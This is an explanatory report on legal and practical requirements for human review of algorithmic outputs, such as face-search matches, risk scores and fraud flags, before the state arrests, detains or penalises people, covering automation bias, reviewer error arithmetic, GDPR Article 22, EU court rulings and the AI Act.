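# Human Review Before Coercive State Action Based on Algorithmic Outputs

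## What human review requirements are and what they are meant to prevent

A human review requirement is a rule that a person must examine an algorithm's output before the state acts on it, or afterwards if the affected person asks. Such rules now exist for policing, border control, criminal justice and welfare administration. They matter most when the state acts coercively, meaning that it imposes something on someone against their will, such as arrest, detention, removal from the country, a penalty or the recovery of an alleged debt.

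Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms. According to Green, policymakers want the accuracy and consistency that algorithms promise, but fear that a tool will be wrong or biased and that a fixed formula won't account for a person's circumstances. A human reviewer is supposed to guard against both problems. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, find that the European rules are also meant to keep someone in the agency answerable for the decision and give the citizen a way to contest it.

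When the law requires a person to review an algorithm's output before an arrest, that person could contribute a good deal or only a signature. The wording of the rule often doesn't specify which.

### What the reviewer looks at

Four sorts of output come up repeatedly:

- A candidate list is the ranked set of similar faces that a face search returns.
- A risk score estimates how likely someone is to do something. COMPAS, a tool in American criminal courts, predicts whether a defendant will face arrest again within two years.
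- A fraud flag marks a person or a claim as suspicious. SyRI, a Dutch government system, produced "risk reports" on people whom it linked to possible benefit or tax fraud.
- A recommendation proposes the action itself, for instance that a judge release a defendant before trial.

The reviewer's task depends on the type of algorithmic output. A face match is right or wrong, and someone can in principle find out which. A high risk score isn't wrong just because the defendant never reoffends, so the reviewer has to make a vaguer judgment about whether the score fits the case.

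In a face search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, and software compares it with a database of faces to find possible matches. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, and developers train it to give similar numbers for two photos of the same person even when the lighting, the angle or the person's age differs. It then gives each comparison a similarity score and ranks the results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind Britain's Police National Database, describes two settings: the number of top matches to return, and the threshold, which is the minimum score for inclusion on the candidate list.

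Without a threshold, the software returns a list of lookalikes even when the person in the probe image is not in the database. The laboratory searched about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the correct face came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, that success rate fell to 91.9%, but no search for an absent person produced a candidate. At 0.8, false candidates appeared in 0.04% of searches for white subjects and 5.5% of searches for Black subjects. Most of these photographs were of good quality, and a blurred still from a shop camera is harder to match.

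The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that the confidence levels some systems display may not correspond to the true probability of a correct match. A score of 0.9, for example, does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the match is right.

The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes two main ways police use face searches. In retrospective use, officers take an image from CCTV, a phone or social media after a crime and search it against custody photographs. They run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the national database. A trained operator looks through the results and passes any match to an investigating officer, who should weigh it with the other evidence. In live use, cameras scan people walking past and the software compares them with a watchlist of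 people the police are looking for. An alert goes to an officer on the street, who decides what to do. This officer has very little time but can talk to the person, while a retrospective reviewer has time to look for an alibi.

The factsheet concludes that facial recognition "is not automated decision making", because officers always decide how to use a suggested match. How reassuring this is depends on what officers do to reach that decision.

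### Three rules that people confuse

The phrase "human in the loop" covers rules that protect people in quite different ways.

Under a prior review rule, a person must decide before the action takes effect. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the European Commission's example of a rule that only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. European data protection law makes this approach the default by restricting solely automated decisions, in which no person takes a meaningful part.

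Under review on request, the automated decision takes effect first, and a person reconsiders it if the affected individual asks. The Commission's example is a refused credit card. Green objects that this puts the burden on people after the harm has happened, and that many of them lack the knowledge or means to request a review. For example, suppose an agency sends 100 mistaken debt notices, 20 recipients ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 12. The other 88 notices stand, including 80 that no reviewer saw.

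A corroboration rule requires independent evidence pointing to the same person before an output can justify action. The US Department of Justice recommends that police treat face search results as a lead and not as "the sole basis for identification or probable cause". Probable cause is the factual basis that the US Constitution requires for an arrest or a warrant. New York's police force, the NYPD, combines corroboration with prior review. Several people must analyse the software's suggestions before an investigator sees a possible match, and the match still does not establish cause to arrest.

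An officer could satisfy a prior review rule by studying two photographs for an hour and concluding that they show the same man, even with no other evidence against him. A corroboration rule would require further evidence, such as the suspect's fingerprints at the scene, but the officer would not have to look at the photographs again. Some laws do not make clear which of the two they require. The EU directive on airline passenger data, for example, bars harmful decisions taken "only by reason of the automated processing", which could mean that a human must decide, or that the human must have some further ground for deciding.

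### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping is approving an output without independently checking whether it is right. A badly drafted rule can encourage it. If the law restricts only "solely" automated decisions, an agency can avoid the restriction, at least on a literal reading, by adding a nominal reviewer. Twenty of the 41 documents in Green's survey restrict only such decisions. Another 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", a word that none defines precisely. In this report, meaningful review means that someone with the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result actually considers the case.

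Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. It can affect even a conscientious reviewer. Green separates errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, from errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice despite contrary evidence. Errors of commission are the main worry with coercive action. More time and closer supervision might stop rubber-stamping, but a reviewer could still interpret every file in light of the machine's conclusion.

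*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reviewer's task into parts that can fail separately. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that can be carried out in the time allowed. Without these conditions, an agency may make its staff responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real power to do so.

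*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the awkwardness of adopting these systems to improve on human judgement and then appointing the same fallible humans to check the results, as organisations often do. Reviewers who are less accurate than the system can still catch some of its errors, and the paper cites cases where human operators did, but the benefit needs to be measured.

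### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose software flags 1,000 people and 100 of the flags are wrong. A reviewer examines them all.

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the reviewer | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Leading to action | 40 | 855 | 895 |

The reviewer stops 60% of wrong outputs (the catch rate) and 5% of right ones (the wrongful override rate), which amounts to 10.5% of all outputs (the override rate). Review reduces the share of actions that are wrong from 10% to 4.5% (40 of the 895 that go ahead), but it also stops 45 justified actions.

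In general, if *e* is the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate:

- override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*
- share of actions that are wrong = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *w*)]

Review therefore lowers the share of wrong actions only when *c* is larger than *w*. A reviewer who stopped 10.5% of the flags at random would have the same override rate as the reviewer in the table, but the error share would stay at 10%.

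The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, because a clerk can count departures from the output without knowing whether the reviewer or the software was right. For the same reason, it reveals little on its own about how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose two agencies each have 1,000 flags and an override rate of 1%. In the first, only 10 flags are wrong, and the reviewer stops nine of those and one right flag. Of the 990 actions that go ahead, one is wrong. In the second, 100 flags are wrong, and a reviewer who barely looks stops one wrong flag and nine right ones. Of the 990 actions that go ahead, 99 are wrong. To tell the two agencies apart, someone has to check which flags were right in a sample of cases, including cases the reviewer approved.

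The starting error share *e* is also easy to get wrong. The officer on the street needs the share of alerts that are wrong, but the College of Policing's *Terminology* for live facial recognition defines the false alert rate as a proportion of everyone who walks past the camera. The Home Office puts the worst-case false alert rate at 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 images, and the chance of recognising someone on the list at 89%. If 60,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the watchlist, those figures give about ten false alerts and nine true ones. Roughly half the alerts would be wrong, even with a false alert rate under 0.02%. The Home Office adds that the rate in practice has been far better than the worst case.

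### When the reviewer and the machine make the same mistakes

A reviewer's catch rate depends on which errors the machine makes, though the table shows it as fixed. A false match reaches a reviewer because the software rated the two faces as similar, and the reviewer may well find them similar too.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* with 801 untrained volunteers. Each saw 12 pairs of high-quality photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as similar enough to match at some threshold, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest band of thresholds and 21% of those from the strictest. The false matches that remain at a strict threshold are harder to spot because the easy ones have been removed. A strict threshold is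 still worth having because false matches become about a hundred times rarer between those two bands, while the share that reviewers miss grows about two and a half times.

The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers chose the lowest-scoring true matches above the strictest threshold, and because most of the pairs were false, which may have pushed people towards answering "different". Nobody told the volunteers what the algorithm had concluded, so automation bias played no part in these results.

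Edakoth and colleagues summarise how well people told true matches from false ones with a statistic called sensitivity, or *d′*. In this report's terms, *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful override rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity fell from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.24 in the strictest. For the reviewer in the table who is reluctant to override and wrongly stops only 5% of right flags, that fall would reduce the catch rate from about 57% to about 34%. At the lower sensitivity, 7.2% of the resulting actions would be wrong.

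Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to, for the same reason. A second reviewer with the rates in the table would cut the 40 remaining errors to 16 if the two people erred independently. But the software and the first reviewer both got those 40 cases wrong, and a second reviewer looking at the same two photographs may make nearly all the same mistakes.

Eyewitness corroboration can also fail, because a witness who chooses the software's candidate may be responding to the same resemblance as the software. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) had 104 students memorise a face and then look for it among six photographs. In some lineups, the closest lookalike from a face search replaced the person they had memorised. Students picked the lookalike 8% of the time when it came from a database of 500 images,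 and 20% of the time when it came from a database of about 24,000, because a larger database contains closer lookalikes. Police databases can hold tens of millions of images. This risk is a reason for Indiana's new rule that police must have other evidence before they hold a lineup that includes the software's candidate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) states that combining two judges can beat either one alone when they make different mistakes. It found considerable room for such gains across 35,613 human judgements, but people corrected the AI's errors less often when they worked with the forms of AI assistance it tested. An officer who finds out where the suspect was on the day of the crime is more likely to make different mistakes from the algorithm's, because that information does not depend on how anyone's face looks.

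## European data protection law on decisions taken solely by machine

European law has restricted automated decisions about people for almost fifty years. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 forbade courts to base any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public officials and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as their only ground for a decision.

In 1995 the European Community adopted the milder version of this rule. Article 15 of its data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated things about them, such as their conduct or creditworthiness. Lazcoz and de Hert call the provision pioneering but say that authorities rarely enforced it and organisations easily got around it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it on 25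 May 2018.

### What Article 22 requires

The article has four paragraphs:

1. People have a right not to face solely automated decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.
2. This does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.
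3. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.
4. Even then, the decision may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, without explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. Safeguards are necessary in both cases.

Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. A formal demand to repay a benefit would have one too.

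The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU law until 2018, read paragraph 1 as a ban, although it is worded like a right that people have to claim. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2023, and Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* explains that nobody has to invoke the rule for it to apply. This matters for welfare claimants, few of whom know that software assessed them. If the rule were only a right to object, an agency could lawfully automate every decision until someone complained.

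The exception that matters for the state is authorisation by law, because a benefits office doesn't usually have a contract with claimants, and consent means little when the alternative is losing an income. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR does not specify which safeguards an authorising law must contain. The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) covers only decisions based on contract or consent. A national parliament can therefore let an agency issue penalties or debt notices automatically, and Article 22 does not itself guarantee that a person will look at the case before or after the decision.

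Countries have used this freedom differently. German administrative procedure law allows a fully automated decision only where a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. The Dutch law that implements the GDPR lets public bodies automate decisions that their legal duties or public tasks require, but not on the basis of profiling. Both limits make sense because a reviewer is there to exercise judgement. Applying a fixed tax rate to a declared income needs little judgement, whereas a fraud flag is an inference about a person that may be wrong in the particular case.

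### Why the police fall under a different text

The Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, covers the work of authorities that prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime or carry out criminal penalties. Both laws date from 2016, and Article 11 of the directive contains the equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22. Article 22 therefore does not govern arrests, although discussions of facial recognition often cite it. Tax, benefit and most immigration decisions remain under the GDPR. Which law applies depends on the purpose of the work as well as the type of agency, so a tax authority recovering a debt is under the GDPR, while its criminal investigators are under the directive.

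| | GDPR Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A right, which the Court of Justice reads as a ban | An instruction to member states to ban such decisions |
| Effects that trigger it | Legal or similarly significant | Adverse legal effects, or significant effects |
| Exceptions | Contract, law, explicit consent | Law only |
| Human intervention on request | Guaranteed for contract and consent; otherwise depends on the authorising law | Guaranteed |
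| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Suitable safeguards |
| Discriminatory profiling | No separate rule | Banned where it discriminates on the basis of sensitive data |

The police directive is in some respects the stricter of the two. It has no consent exception, and any law that authorises an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention. It is looser on sensitive data, which directly affects face searches because the directive treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive.

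Human intervention on request is also a weak protection against an arrest, because the person has already spent time in a cell before they can ask for it. Within Article 11, only the ban itself could prevent a wrongful arrest, and it is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

### When a nominal reviewer takes a decision outside the rule

Article 22 and Article 11 stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, so an agency has an incentive to add a nominal reviewer.

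If a nominal reviewer took a decision outside Article 22, the agency would escape the ban and the person affected could also lose an explanation, because the GDPR's clearest duty to explain an automated decision applies to decisions that Article 22 covers. Lazcoz and de Hert add that people have no right to learn about or have access to the human whose involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22. Someone who receives a debt notice usually can't tell how long the reviewer spent on it.

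The Working Party tried to close this gap in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. It advised that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines in May 2018.

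The guidelines are persuasive but not binding, and they leave a problem of proof. A job description can show that a caseworker had the authority to reject a fraud flag, but not that the caseworker ever considered doing so. To address this, the Working Party said organisations should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Lazcoz and de Hert build on these assessments, arguing that agencies should have to produce evidence throughout a system's life that human intervention is meaningful, so that people don't have to enforce it case by case. The weakness of relying on these assessments is that the agency writes them itself.

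### SCHUFA and the score that decides in practice

In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered a credit score and the weight that others gave it.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A lender refused an applicant a loan based on a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

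The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court relied on the fact that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the possible involvement of bank staff made no difference.

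Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker. The bank would owe an explanation but generally could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

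Public agencies often divide the work in the same way, with one body scoring people for fraud risk and another stopping their payments. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the scoring body could be the one taking the decision, and it would need a law authorising it to do so. The argument should extend to the police directive, since Article 11 uses the same word "solely". But the ruling concerned lending contracts, and a government could argue that an official with a statutory duty to decide is in a different position from a bank clerk.

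Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the test to the state within weeks. The public employment service wanted to use an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and the estimate would influence the support they received. A lower court had accepted that this fell outside Article 22 because advisers had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in December 2023, because whether Article 22 applied depended on how far the score would actually determine what the advisers did.

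"Draws strongly" is a better test than asking whether a human was present, but it is still imprecise. The Court set no numerical threshold, and the evidence in SCHUFA was essentially a rate of agreement. Reviewers can agree with an output for good or bad reasons, so a court that looked only at the rate would treat the careful and careless agencies in the previous section's example alike.

### What the Amsterdam court asked about the reviewers

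The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the reviewers' work more closely in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It said a specialist team checked the software's signals before any deactivation, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court, however, found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established what qualifications and knowledge the team had, and nobody had discussed the suspicions with the drivers in person. In the Ola case, the court also applied Article 22 to automated pay deductions and to the use of fraud scores.

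This approach is more useful than a rate of agreement for judging an individual case. A reviewer who talks to the driver may hear an explanation that is not in the data, such as a closed road that led to a strange route. The court also expected the company to prove that the review was real, which a driver has no means of disproving.

The largest penalty under Article 22 came three years later. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises a decision by the Dutch data protection authority, which acted on complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed the decision. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over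 automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

SCHUFA and the large fine against Uber make it harder to maintain Lazcoz and de Hert's 2022 description of Article 22 as an unenforceable, second-class right. However, enforcement has fallen mainly on companies. When campaigners challenged SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud detection system, the Hague District Court struck down the legislation in 2020 under the right to private life. It did not settle whether the system's risk reports were automated decisions under Article 22. The Uber case was also easier to decide because the regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, so the fine doesn't establish how good a human reviewer must be.

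### The right to an explanation

People can contest a decision more effectively if they know what it was based on. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

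According to the Court, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed technical account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The organisation might instead show how far different data would have changed the outcome. Rijo notes that if the organisation believes the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the organisation's interests against the person's.

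Suppose a benefits agency flags a claimant for fraud because a database records two adults at the address. An explanation that the flag would disappear if only one adult lived there would show the claimant which document to send, and would help the caseworker just as much. A reviewer who sees only "high risk" has nothing specific to check, and is in the same position as the bank that received a SCHUFA score without the reasons behind it. However, the ruling concerns the organisation's duties to the affected person and creates no separate duty to inform the reviewer.

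Suspects have a weaker right than borrowers to learn how an automated decision was made. The Law Enforcement Directive gives them access to information such as the purpose of the processing and the source of the data, but not the logic of an automated decision. States can also restrict access to protect an investigation. The directive's preamble lists an explanation among the safeguards for automated decisions, but its articles do not require one.

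### Passenger data and the review of every match

Under the EU's 2016 passenger data directive, airlines send booking records to a national Passenger Information Unit. The unit automatically compares them with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with predetermined criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A criterion might combine an unusual route with a late booking, for example. A person must individually review every match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority, and the directive does not use the word "solely" in its rule for this first stage of review.

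The Court of Justice examined this system in Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group and decided on 21 June 2022. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. One of its concerns was the number of mistakes. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found the match was wrong for at least five out of six people the automated checks had identified.

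According to European Commission figures for 2019, the automated checks matched 0.59% of passengers, and after review the units passed on 0.11% to the authorities. Reviewers therefore stopped about 81% of the matches.

These reviewers were clearly not rubber-stamping. But the share of errors they caught can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody independently established how many of the 110 were right or how many of the 480 were mistakes. The errors may also have been unusually easy to find. Booking records often lack a date of birth, so a passenger can match a wanted person by sharing a name. An officer with access to a fuller record can quickly rule out such a match, whereas one comparing two similar faces has no such quick check.

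The Court set out what the review must involve:

- National law must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that they respect fundamental rights and treat similar cases alike.
- Reviewers need objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated checks discriminated.
- If the review does not give grounds for reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on.
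- The unit must keep records of its reviews, so that others can verify whether they were lawful.
- The authorities that receive a match must prefer the result of the human review to that of the automated processing.

This requirement is considerably more demanding than one that only calls for someone to be involved, because it specifies what the reviewer has to establish and what happens if they can't. The human decision also has priority, so an officer who rejects a match should not have to justify contradicting the computer. In practice, that depends on whether managers respect this priority.

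The Court also held that the requirement for "predetermined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. Because such systems are opaque, it might be impossible to understand why one had produced a match. That could make the individual review pointless and prevent the passenger from challenging the result in court.

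The scope of the ruling is open to dispute. A narrow reading confines it to passenger data, because the Court was interpreting the word "predetermined", which appears in neither Article 22 nor Article 11. That reading may also exclude models that are trained once and then frozen, since they do not change their own criteria in use. But the Court's reasoning is broader than its conclusion, because a frozen neural network can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, leaving a reviewer equally unable to find out why it flagged someone. France's Constitutional Council had set a similar limit in 2018, when it barred agencies from basing an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

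### The United Kingdom

British courts considered human review in live face recognition before Parliament changed the law on automated decisions. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of the technology in Cardiff. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the use was unlawful because the legal framework left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, and because the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient.

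The human check came up because public bodies in Britain must consider how their policies affect equality. The force had never properly investigated whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities, but it pointed out that an officer always looked at a match before anyone intervened. The court did not accept this check as a substitute for investigating. It observed that people also make mistakes, particularly in identifying others, and that the force still had to find out whether the software was biased.

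That reasoning fits the evidence that reviewers miss more false matches when the faces are more alike. If software produces more false matches for one group, reviewers will see more innocent people from that group and wrongly confirm some of them as matches. A police force can't know how many false matches its reviewers need to catch unless it measures the software's errors first.

Parliament then moved away from the EU's default with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, organisations may now take significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British agency therefore no longer needs a specific exception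 to automate a decision that uses no sensitive data, and the standard protection for such decisions is now review on request rather than prior review.

The Act improves the wording by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Even on a literal reading, a case no longer falls outside the rule because a person merely approved the machine's output. But the Act does not fully define "meaningful". Whoever assesses the involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. They could use this power to raise the standard, or to approve a brief check that a court would have rejected.

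Separate provisions of the same Act cover police decisions with adverse effects. The safeguards are similar, but a force can withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation, public security or national security. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In those cases the affected person might not know there was anything to contest, and the reconsideration could come after the harm.

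Face recognition stays under tighter limits because it uses sensitive biometric data. Without explicit consent, a police force can act on a match with no meaningful human involvement only if a law requires or authorises the decision. British forces maintain that an officer always decides, so the dispute is likely to be about whether that officer's involvement is meaningful. An officer who has a few seconds to compare a face in the street with a photograph on a phone is certainly involved, but it is less clear that the involvement is meaningful, especially if the officer always makes the stop and checks afterwards. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police use of the technology.

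### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It wanted to remove the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions from Article 22. The new text would have allowed a significant decision to be "based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations that are now exceptions.

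Logically, the change permits almost the same decisions as before, because "only where" still excludes everything else. The objection is that courts, which tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, might be more generous to organisations if the article began with what is allowed. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, counted the change among several that would have affected core structural elements of the GDPR. It welcomed signs that member states were dropping the change.

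Under the Commission's other change, which had a more definite effect, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision instead. Under the existing text, someone can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan if a bank employee could assess the application.

The two EU-level data protection bodies adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. The Council presidency, which leads negotiations among the member states, considered the opinion while redrafting. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps Article 22 as both a right and a prohibition with limited exceptions. The point about contracts remains in recital 38, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles.

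A draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), likewise restored the right and moved the exceptions into the first paragraph. The recital still stated that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also take, and added that the organisation should choose the least intrusive automated method when several are equally effective.

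Member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but not Article 22. The June draft therefore indicates the Council's direction on automated decisions, though the wording may have changed between June and October. The position is not yet law. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, probably in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

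The changes in the June draft would make little difference to coercive action by the state. Agencies seldom rely on the contract exception, and the draft would keep the exception for decisions authorised by law. The guaranteed right to human intervention would still cover only decisions based on contract or consent, not those authorised by law. The package would not amend the Law Enforcement Directive, so the rule for police would stay the same.

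## The EU AI Act's rules for police and border systems

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restrict decisions in which no person takes a real part. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates how developers build an AI system and how authorities use it. The provider, which develops the system, has to meet some duties before any customer receives it. Other duties fall on the deployer, which in policing is usually the force that runs the searches. The Act leaves data protection law in place, so a police force has to comply with both.

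The Act bans a few practices and classifies others as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, law enforcement, migration and border control, and public benefits. Providers must assess the risks of these systems, test and document them, and design them so that people can oversee them.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. This removes the incentive that Article 22 of the GDPR creates to add a nominal reviewer.

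The Act's rules still leave out some coercive uses. They do not cover systems that a state uses exclusively for national security. Software that helps a benefits agency reclaim payments is high-risk, but a recital excludes the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from the law enforcement category.

### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, finances or movements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording.

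In the AI Act, "solely" refers to the evidence behind the prediction, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to whether a person took part in the decision. Software that predicts crime from people's ages, addresses and debts therefore remains illegal even if an officer carefully reads every score.

The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Police who have found a suspect's fingerprints at the scene could therefore use software to help analyse that person's phone records. The exemption doesn't cover an officer who starts with a high score and then looks for facts to justify it.

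The ban is weakened by uncertainty about how much other evidence a tool needs before its prediction no longer rests "solely" on a profile. A provider might add old convictions to the inputs and argue that the ban no longer applies. Annex III lists tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending as high-risk, so the Act clearly leaves some of them lawful. A tool like COMPAS, which uses a defendant's criminal record, would probably fall into this category. The ban also doesn't cover forecasts about places, such as a map of likely burglaries, or predictions of administrative breaches that are not crimes.

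### Live face recognition

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using live face recognition in publicly accessible spaces, except where strictly necessary to:

- search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine terrorist threat;
- find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

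A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or independent authority has to authorise each use in advance, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

This authorisation normally comes before any match. The judge decides whether the search is necessary and proportionate, but not whether the person later matched is the right one. A separate rule forbids any decision "based solely on the output" that has an adverse legal effect. This rule plainly covers an arrest, but less clearly covers a brief stop to check someone's identity, which is often the first consequence of an alert.

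Article 5(2) also limits live searches to confirming the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". A general watchlist of 10,000 images, the size used in the British Home Office's worst-case figures, would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

Article 5 sets no minimum similarity score for a match, although this threshold determines how many false alerts officers receive. The German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte objects to the lack of a binding minimum in Frankfurt in its court filing against biometric video surveillance there, *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026).

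A recital excludes border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces", so this ban does not prevent a live face search at passport control. The Act's main protection there would be its high-risk rules.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 governs the design of human oversight. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to:

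- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

This is much more specific than Article 22, but it mostly covers what the reviewer could do. Nothing in the list requires the reviewer to examine a particular case, and the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities. The provision on automation bias is particularly modest. A provider might try to satisfy it with a training slide or an on-screen warning, even if reviewers then approved every match.

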